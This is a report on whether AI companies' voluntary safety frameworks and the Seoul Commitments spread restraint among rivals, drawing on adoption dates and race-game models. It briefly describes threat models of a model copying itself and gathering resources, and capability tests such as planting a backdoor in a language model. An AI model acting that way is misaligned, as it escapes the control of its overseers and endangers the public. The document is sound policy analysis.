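# Whether one AI company's self-restraint leads others to follow: the evidence from voluntary safety commitments

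## What the companies promised, and what it would take to show that restraint spread

Since 2023, a dozen AI companies have published documents in which each company names dangerous abilities that a future model might have, explains how it will test for them, and commits to certain steps if it finds them. These documents are generally called safety frameworks, though each company has its own title for them. The dozen includes most of the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. No law required the first frameworks, so they offer a test of whether competitors follow a company that restrains itself or only gain a lead over it. Restraint here means giving up or delaying something the company would otherwise have done, to its own disadvantage.

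Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, went first with a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September of that year. A few weeks later, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it had published the policy because it would like all frontier developers to adopt one. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete by solving safety problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar documents by May 2024, when sixteen companies promised governments to do likewise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, launched in Seoul and known as the Seoul Commitments. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that its policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". The same post introduced a rewritten policy without the old pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions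 to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained the change by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead". The policy could have influenced other companies without slowing them down if the parts they adopted demanded little of them.

### How a safety framework works

A framework begins with a threat, meaning a way a model could cause great harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only catastrophes, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic saw two routes to such a catastrophe: people misusing a model, for example to build biological weapons, and a model acting on its own to copy itself and gather resources. A test measures how much of the relevant ability a model has. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company must act, and a safeguard is the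 protection it must then have in place. Under the pause clause, the company promises to stop training the model or hold back its release if the safeguard is not ready.

A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out much the same parts. METR, which was then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The paper added accountability, meaning some way for outsiders to check that a company keeps its promises. For accountability, Anthropic promised that its board would approve every change to the policy and that a named officer would report to the board each quarter.

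Anthropic organized its thresholds and safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous pathogens. It put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, defined level 3, and promised to define level 4 before it trained any level-3 model.

Anthropic's policy requires it to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power, even if that means testing in the middle of training. A successor to Claude 2 trained with sixteen times the effective compute would therefore be tested twice. It might do poorly on the first test, so that training continued, and then set off the alarm on the second. The policy defined the alarm for autonomous abilities quite precisely. Staff give the model tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours,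 such as planting a backdoor in a freely available language model. The model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggers the alarm.

Anthropic aimed for a buffer of about sixfold in effective compute between its warning threshold and the capability it feared. A model just under the threshold at one test can have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, so it should still fall short of that capability if the buffer is as large as intended.

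Anthropic's next step depends on whether it already has level-3 security, which should make theft of the model's weights (the numbers anyone needs to run it) unlikely for criminals and expensive for states. If it does, it switches that security on and continues training. If it does not, it stops training and investigates. If the investigators conclude that the test was too strict, Anthropic writes new tests, amends the public policy and resumes training. If they find the model close to the level-3 threshold, training waits for the safeguards. If the model is already past the threshold, staff lock down the weights and executives consider deleting them. Suppose the imagined model is close to the threshold and Anthropic needs seven months to secure its systems. Keeping the promise then means pausing training for seven months while rivals continue. Before the model can be released, outside experts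 must also try, and fail, to get help with causing a catastrophe from the protected version.

A competitor clause lets a company relax its commitments because of what rivals have done. Anthropic's 2023 policy had one narrow clause of this kind, under which the company could envisage loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also would not treat its own model as safe merely because rivals' models were equally dangerous. METR suggested a broader clause, under which a developer that had exhausted other means of stopping reckless competitors might keep scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The second version of Anthropic's policy contained a broader competitor clause than the first.

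The policy placed almost no new burden on Anthropic when it was published. Anthropic assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude, and the level-2 measures overlapped heavily with voluntary promises it and other companies had made to the White House in July.

### Four things that can spread

When a rival publishes a framework some months later, it may have followed the first company in announcing a policy, in the policy's wording, in complying with it, or in accepting limits that hurt its business. Evidence that it did one of these is not evidence that it did the next.

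By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty companies had joined the Seoul Commitments and twelve companies had published a safety framework. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. A company can therefore be counted as an adopter without having said when it would halt development.

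Compliance depends on what happens inside the company, such as whether staff run the tests on schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares the companies' published documents, warns that the documents may not reflect internal practice and that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger governance. This is a reason for caution both in trusting the documents and in using them to rank companies.

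A company can also comply to the letter and give up nothing, because its models stay below the thresholds or its safeguards arrive on time. Anthropic activated its level-3 safeguards in May 2025, and by its own account the burden on its operations was reasonable. This is decent evidence that Anthropic complied, but it doesn't show what the company would have done had the safeguards been a year late. Publishing a commitment without giving anything up to keep it is paper adoption, and any count of frameworks includes an unknown amount of it. Restraint may also spread only in part. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all the labs jointly, its rivals slow down too, but not to that pace.

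### Five explanations for similar documents

Anthropic published and others came after. At least five explanations fit that bare sequence, and several may hold at once.

If rivals copied Anthropic, their later documents should share features peculiar to Anthropic's, and they should revise when Anthropic does. The order and timing fit. About five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team that would write a development policy covering tests, protective actions and oversight, and OpenAI issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. The form fits less well, because Anthropic gave each model one overall safety level, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind rated each kind of danger separately. OpenAI (2023) also declined the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", arguing that capability can jump without any increase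 in scale. That reason was weak, because Anthropic had already defined scaling to include better algorithms. OpenAI plainly knew of the other policies, but that does not show it wrote its own because of them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, states that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but it does not support this by comparing the texts.

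The companies may instead have drawn on a common source. If so, the parts their policies share should match the source's proposal, Anthropic's document should look derivative too, and firms in contact with the source should publish on their own schedules, whoever goes first. The evidence for this is rather good. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023. It has an interest in claiming that credit, but so does Anthropic, which nonetheless recognised ARC Evals, as METR was then called, for "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its own. METR wrote in September 2023 that it had been consulting several parties and thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt such a policy within a few months. OpenAI also knew the organisation, having given its parent, the Alignment Research Center, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could replicate itself.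 On this account, OpenAI might have published in December 2023 even if Anthropic had published nothing.

If government requests led companies to publish policies, there should instead be a cluster of documents around the date of the request, organized under the government's questions, and few from companies that no minister had approached. Britain's technology secretary asked leading companies for their safety policies in September 2023, ahead of that November's AI Safety Summit, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Seven companies answered under the nine headings listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One heading was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company was to set out in advance the level of danger at which it would slow down or pause. OpenAI's remarks about the name come from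 its answer. Anthropic published its policy in the same month as the request, so dates alone cannot separate their effects. But the request did not produce seven frameworks. METR found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul the following May, had already released detailed policies.

A company that expects regulation publishes a safety policy early, to shape the coming law or to be ready for it. If this explained the spread of safety policies, they would appear while bills are under debate, come mostly from firms that the bills would cover, and move towards the wording of the legal drafts. METR said it hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a testbed for later rules, and Anthropic's 2023 policy cited emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US alongside METR's work. Later wording has moved in the predicted direction,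 with OpenAI eventually publishing a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with requirements in California and the EU. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and a document published under such a duty is not evidence that one company voluntarily followed another.

Companies may also have adopted these documents because they required little. If so, companies should have adopted them quickly and widely, with the least difficulty for firms whose models are far from any threshold, and the wording should be firm on procedure and loose on stopping. METR's counts lean that way, since all twelve frameworks had provisions on accountability and updating, while a third had no condition for halting development. When OpenAI joined the Seoul Commitments, it described them as "aligning with steps we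 have already taken". The low burden explains how so many companies could join, but one of the other explanations is still needed for why the documents began in autumn 2023 and why they took this form.

The order, timing and wording of the promises don't clearly distinguish these explanations. Their predictions differ more clearly when a promise becomes hard to keep. Firms that adopted one because it demanded little of them should soften the most demanding clauses as their models approach the thresholds. If companies were responding to government requests or the prospect of law, they should keep their promises while officials maintain the pressure and gradually abandon them once it stops. A developer persuaded by METR's reasoning should keep its promise even if Anthropic drops its own. If companies were copying Anthropic, they should follow it both when it tightens its policy and when it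 loosens it. Williams and Freund worried in 2026 that others would treat Anthropic's loosening of its policy as an excuse to weaken theirs.

Showing that restraint spread would require a case in which one company gave up something of value, a rival later gave up something comparable, and there was reason to think the rival would not have done so anyway. It would also require ruling out a common cause, such as an accident or a new law, that moved both companies. A rival's statement that it held back because the first company did would help, although executives have reasons to claim that motive whether or not they had it.

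### What the record can bear

The sample is small. About twenty companies have signed the Seoul Commitments, and only some of them compete at the frontier. There is also no control group, since nobody can observe how the same industry would have behaved if Anthropic had published nothing.

The companies are also not independent of one another, because they draw on the same small community of people. METR credited Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, with much of the idea's intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky for helping to frame it. Anthropic acknowledged Christiano in its 2023 policy, and Karnofsky later led the 2026 rewrite from inside Anthropic. Their similar documents therefore cannot count as separate decisions in the way that the choices of unconnected firms would.

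Restraint is hardest to observe when it would demand the most of a company, because the company itself judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic also found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low, while a long laboratory trial left it unclear whether the risk was high. An outsider who sees no pause therefore cannot easily tell whether the safeguards were ready in time or the company read an ambiguous result in its own favour.

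## When it pays a company to follow a cautious rival

A company that holds back gives its rivals a chance to get ahead, so a rival has reason to hold back too only if something makes up for the ground it would lose. Anthropic's theory is that competition itself can do this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a company can show by example that responsible practices are possible and then use "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. He adds that this "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

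### The channels, and the price of leading

Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. He writes that many of the people Anthropic hired came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect, but only sometimes, with customers and the media. Rivals can also use a company's safety techniques once it publishes them.

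Amodei is an interested party, since he runs the company whose strategy the argument justifies. By late October 2026 Anthropic had also filed for a public share offering, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his AI newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei's account of recruitment doesn't say what X is or identify any rival, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite X whether or not it was the deciding factor, leading rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. That might not weaken the pull on rivals, at least for a while, but it makes the candidates' statements poor evidence of their motives.

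*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines the customer channel by modeling a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not capture all the value its safety work creates for others. Frontier developers are in the provider's position whenever they sell access to other businesses.

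Mowshowitz's larger objection is that to influence rivals from the front, Anthropic has to build models as strong as anyone's, which gives those rivals a reason to build faster. In his view, Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one to the top on safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are still far from adequate, and because a company can also influence its rivals from second place.

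Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that being ahead accelerates the field, and he grants in a footnote that a company can also influence its rivals from behind, though less powerfully. But in an October 2026 reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and he called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. Neither he nor Mowshowitz quantifies the difference, although their disagreement depends heavily on its size.

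### A game for two companies

A simple game shows how strong a company's incentive must be for it to follow a cautious rival. Two companies each choose whether to develop carefully or fast. Each cell of the table gives the company's payoff first and its rival's second. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the thresholds below.

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company careful** | 4, 4 | 0.5, 5.5 |
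| **Company fast** | 5.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

If the rival is careful, going fast earns the company 5.5 instead of 4. If the rival goes fast, going fast earns it 2 instead of 0.5. Going fast is the better choice either way, so both companies do it and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by both being careful.

Suppose recruits, customers and journalists impose a penalty *s* on a company that goes fast beside a careful rival. Going fast then earns 5.5 − *s* and matching the rival earns 4, so matching is better once *s* exceeds 1.5. The penalty doesn't apply when both companies are fast, because neither looks bad next to the other. A company that turns careful alone still drops from 2 to 0.5, so "both fast" remains stable however large *s* is.

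One company has to slow down first, without knowing whether its rival will follow. Compared with what it would get if both stayed fast, it loses 1.5 if the rival does not follow and gains 2 if the rival does. Slowing down first is worthwhile only if the company thinks its rival is more than 43 percent likely to follow.

Whether the careful company needs to lead also depends on *s*. If *s* exceeds 1.5 even when the careful company is second, taking the lead speeds up the race without changing the rival's choice. If *s* exceeds 1.5 only when the careful company is in front, Amodei is right that the strategy needs the lead. If *s* stays below 1.5 in either position, the careful company has sped up the race without getting its rival to follow.

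Suppose a published technique makes careful development cheaper by the same amount, *k*, whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, once *k* exceeds 1.5, a company does better by being careful than by being fast against either kind of rival, and "both fast" is no longer stable. This requires no monitoring, and no company has to take a risk by moving first. But a company that becomes careful because care is now cheap has given up very little, so safety can spread this way even if restraint does not.

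*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, analyzes a table of the same form and adds the company's trust in its rival. If *p* is the probability a company assigns to its rival being careful, then in the game above being careful earns 4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, and going fast earns (5.5 − *s*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Being careful earns more when *p* × *s* exceeds 1.5. A company must therefore be more than 75 percent sure that its rival will be careful if the penalty *s* is 2, and more than 50 percent sure if it is 3.

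Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a higher value for mutual care, a smaller loss for a company that is careful when its rival is not, a smaller gain for the rival that exploits it, and a lower value for both going fast. The penalty *s* affects only the gain from exploiting a careful rival. Fear of a shared catastrophe lowers the value of both going fast, so it could make "both fast" unstable, which *s* cannot do. This would happen if each company believed that racing together was worth less than 0.5 to it.

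They also expect a single round of such a game to make cooperation look harder than it is, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate. But a company can retaliate only if it knows its rival has broken an agreement, and Askell and colleagues warn that when an agreement is vague, it may be unclear what counts as breaking it.

In the game so far, everyone can see which company is careful. Suppose instead that the rival makes the same public promises as the careful company but secretly goes fast. Recruits and customers believe both companies are careful, so the rival avoids the penalty *s* and keeps the full 5.5. Pretending then beats matching no matter how large the penalty is. If outsiders catch the pretence with probability *d*, the pretender expects 5.5 − *d* × *s*, and matching is better only when *d* × *s* exceeds 1.5. A penalty of 3 is enough only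 if outsiders catch more than half of pretenders. The careful company earns 0.5 while its rival pretends, and if it starts to suspect the rival, its best reply is to go fast as well.

The game therefore predicts that companies will adopt commitments only on paper wherever outsiders cannot see their conduct. Companies should copy what recruits and journalists can check, such as whether a safety framework exists and what it covers. They should be slower to copy what only their own staff can see, such as whether a test ran on time or whether an ambiguous result counted as crossing a threshold. The same pattern would appear if companies adopted frameworks only because they required little. The two explanations predict different responses once outsiders can see inside the companies. If the penalty is real, it should then start to change conduct, whereas companies that only wanted an undemanding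 document should resist the inspection or weaken it.

### Races without an audience

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a useful baseline because it models a race in which no recruits or customers punish haste. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity towards the others.

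When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity between teams, capped at 1 (full safety). With µ at 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. If the enmity between two teams is halved, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

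In this model, disaster usually becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. When everything is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. This somewhat supports the idea that a company needs a lead to be cautious. It does not support the further claim that the company's caution then spreads, because the model leaves out the pressures that Amodei says spread it.

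*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much rivals slow down when one lab does. In its model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each puts half of its computing power into making its models more capable. The paper assumes that a race at this speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is far higher than most surveys of AI researchers report. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three labs follow the slower lab's rule. One lab's restraint achieves about 27 percent of what a common rule would.

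Whether rivals slow down or speed up when one lab slows down slightly depends on the assumed value of the prize. With three labs, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. The paper's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. The model assumes that labs care only about the prize, the delay and the danger. Any pressure to follow that came from recruits or customers would be additional.

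The same model suggests that labs would offset part of the benefit of sharing safety techniques by going faster. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the labs respond to the lower danger by raising their research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 66 percent, compared with 63 percent if the labs had kept their pace. Across the improvements that the paper tests, the faster pace cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

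### When pledges hold

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) deals directly with pledges. In its model, two players race towards a large prize over many rounds. Acting safely reduces a player's payoff each round and moves the player forward at speed 1. Acting unsafely avoids that loss and is faster, but a disaster may then wipe out everything the unsafe player has won. If unsafe play is one and a half times as fast, individual and common interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, unsafe play is better for the players as a group, and above it, safety is in each player's own interest. The model leaves out harm to anyone other than the players, so its lower limit would be too high for a catastrophe.

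Before playing, the two players can agree to act safely, and the agreement stands only if both accept. If one breaks it, either the other player or an outside institution punishes the offender by slowing it down. Han and colleagues then let a population of 100 players copy whichever strategies do best. The five strategies include one that pledges and then cheats, and one that keeps the pledge, punishes cheaters, and acts unsafely whenever the other player refuses to commit.

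At the lower risks in the conflict range, the strategy that punishes cheats dominates. Players who act safely without any agreement dominate only at higher risks, where safety is already nearly in their own interest. Restraint spreads in this model mostly because it is conditional. The model therefore fits Anthropic's 2023 policy poorly, because Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, except under one emergency clause.

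Cheats can survive when punishing them does a lot of harm to the punisher, for example when the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation as a punishment that harms the punisher less, which is close to what Amodei describes. But in their model, players always learn when a partner has cheated. This assumption matters a lot because frontier developers mostly judge their own compliance and outsiders see little of it.

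Fear of disaster can also sustain restraint without pledges or penalties. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

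The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. At low danger, the firms cannot sustain pacing, which means advancing together no faster than safety does. At high danger, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. In between, both racing and pacing are stable. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of this middle range, two firms that are level at the threshold each get 0.40 from pacing together and about 0.34 from racing together, in units of current profit. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets slightly less than it would by racing on. At this level of danger, a firm gains from restraint only if its rival is already disposed to slow down in response.

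The rival also responds late. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and both firms pace only after that. A leader that slows down must therefore be willing to lose its whole lead before its rival shows any restraint.

There is a little experimental evidence that being behind matters for people too. In a race game by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces with language models as players, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices do no harm until the end, when they raise the company's chance of losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people took account of what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development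 more often.

This finding counts against the argument that a company should get ahead in order to influence its rivals, because a longer lead leaves them further behind. It is only weak evidence about companies, though, because experimental participants don't have employees who might resign or customers who might leave, and the race to the top relies on those pressures.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities from each other for a time, as AI companies do when they use a model internally before releasing it. Racing is then an equilibrium, no matter how short the delay is. In the middle range of danger, pacing remains an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

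Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, but in their model each team sets its safety level once and cannot react to the others. Knowing that a rival is close then gives a team a reason to cut precautions, and the team cannot punish a rival that cuts them first. Frontier developers release new models every few months and can respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits them better. If so, mutual restraint becomes easier to sustain the sooner each company learns what its rivals have built.

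## Which companies adopted safety frameworks, and under what pressure

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework far more easily than whether it follows one. If companies matched Anthropic to avoid looking careless by comparison, the effect should therefore be clearest in their publication dates. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of March 2025. The table lists them in rough order of publication, with the month each joined the Seoul Commitments.

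| Company | Framework | First version | Joined the Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024, before the Seoul summit | May 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By mid-March 2025 | May 2024 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By mid-March 2025 | February 2025 |
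| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By mid-March 2025 | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By mid-March 2025 | May 2024 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | May 2024 |
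| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By the end of March 2025 | February 2025 |

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had eleven safety frameworks in mid-March 2025. A METR survey later that month covered all twelve that had been published by then, and METR still counted twelve in December. So three companies, including Anthropic, published frameworks in the eight months from Anthropic's policy to the Seoul summit. Nine more did so in the ten months after the summit, and none in the nine months after that.

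The total depends partly on what METR counts as a framework. METR includes xAI's draft, as well as documents from Nvidia and Cohere that emphasize not only catastrophes but also harms in particular fields, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination. It leaves out IBM's summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. A stricter or looser count would change the total by a few but not the pattern, because all these borderline documents also appeared between the Seoul summit and the end of March 2025.

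### What the companies promised in Seoul

The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit they hosted together. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Each framework had to name thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The company had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, including protection for unreleased model weights. It also had to say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or release a model at all if no safeguard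 could keep its risks low enough. This promise is close to the pause clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Thirteen of the sixteen companies had not yet published a framework.

The commitments include no penalty for a company that breaks them, no body to check compliance and no deadline after the French summit. Companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company whose models trail the best ones could argue that most of the commitments do not apply to it yet, although the promise to publish does not explicitly exempt such companies.

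Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported four additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

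Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework in May 2024, seven published one, as did two of the four late joiners. The promise therefore led at most nine of the seventeen companies that still had to publish a framework to do so. Inflection AI did not publish one, although its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that he looked forward to discussing the company's safety framework at the French summit.

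### The first three frameworks

Imitation explains the first three frameworks fairly well. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognized other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. This acknowledgment is better evidence of influence than the order of publication. But the words "Responsible Scaling Policies" link to METR's paper, not to Anthropic's policy, which fits METR being a common source at least as well as it fits OpenAI copying Anthropic.

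In the same passage, OpenAI called the framework another way to meet the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had made those commitments to the White House two months before Anthropic published its policy. So Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework, was already under some government pressure to adopt safety measures when it set that example.

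OpenAI could also build on the Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability and had already reviewed GPT-4. In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that the board had some of the features people discussed as part of responsible scaling policies, and that lessons from the GPT-4 review would inform the new framework. The board ruled only on releases, but the Preparedness Framework also barred OpenAI from continuing to develop a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. This restriction on development is the part of the framework most likely to owe something to METR or Anthropic.

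The British government's request of September 2023 allows a rough comparison of six companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all answered it in October, according to the UK Government, and all could read Anthropic's policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, while Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs only after governments had set a deadline. Neither the request nor Anthropic's example was enough on its own. Microsoft fits the imitation account especially poorly, since it shared a safety board with OpenAI and still had no framework five months after OpenAI published its own.

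Some companies may answer voluntary requests more readily than others. In February 2025, the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a questionnaire on which developers can publish details of their safety practices. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares nine AI companies, six of them based in G7 countries. Of those six, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted substantive answers to the questionnaire, and Meta, xAI and Mistral submitted none. If the three that answered are generally more willing to publish their safety practices, they might have published frameworks early even without a leader to follow.

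Google DeepMind's timing is also ambiguous because it published its framework in the same month as the Seoul summit, when it presumably knew that governments were about to ask for one. OpenAI's framework is therefore the strongest evidence that Anthropic influenced another company, though Anthropic probably influenced the timing and scope of a document that OpenAI had other reasons to write.

### Nine frameworks and a deadline

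Anthropic's example explains the timing of the next nine frameworks less well. By May 2024, its policy had been public for eight months, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not produced their own. Frameworks began to appear in quantity after these and other companies signed a promise with a deadline. At least four of the nine date from February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Nvidia joined the commitments that month and published its framework by the end of March.

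xAI's framework looks like the work of a company trying to meet a date. It was a draft, and it described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage the safety of xAI's models. OpenAI, which already had a framework, also treated the summit as an occasion to account for itself. In OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published three days before the summit, it reported its progress on the promises it had made at the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea.

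The deadline may not explain all nine. Naver, Magic, Meta and Microsoft had published by mid-March 2025, and any that did so in the summer of 2024 acted months before the deadline. Such a company could still have been keeping its Seoul promise, but the approaching summit would not explain its timing.

The governments behind the deadline had little legal power to enforce it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, note that Britain hosted the first safety summit without regulating frontier AI development, and that it lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Britain and South Korea could instead offer a public list of names, a date and an event where ministers and journalists might ask about missing frameworks. This is the kind of reputational penalty that makes it worthwhile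 to follow a careful rival in the two-company game, but here governments organized it, and it probably weakened after the event.

Anthropic may still have influenced the nine indirectly. The Seoul Commitments covered thresholds, safeguards tied to them and a promise to stop, which are the main parts of the frameworks that already existed. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said in the government's press release that the commitments would promote "broader implementation" of practices like the Preparedness Framework. In October 2023, the British government had also described responsible capability scaling as something several companies were already putting into action. Three of the sixteen companies had already written frameworks, which may have made it easier to ask the rest for one.

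That indirect effect is difficult to measure because METR and the British government were promoting similar ideas at the same time. The government might have asked for frameworks even if no company had produced one. Or it might have settled for something vaguer, as the White House did earlier that summer when it obtained promises on practices such as red-teaming (testers trying to make a model misbehave) and the security of model weights.

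### The companies that never published

In late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories did not have the kind of framework they had promised. Besides IBM and Samsung, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI as lacking one.

Three of those eight are Chinese, and whether the commitments influenced Chinese developers at all is a separate question. But signatories from other countries outside the United States also lagged. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published frameworks, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere, or three of six excluding the Chinese companies.

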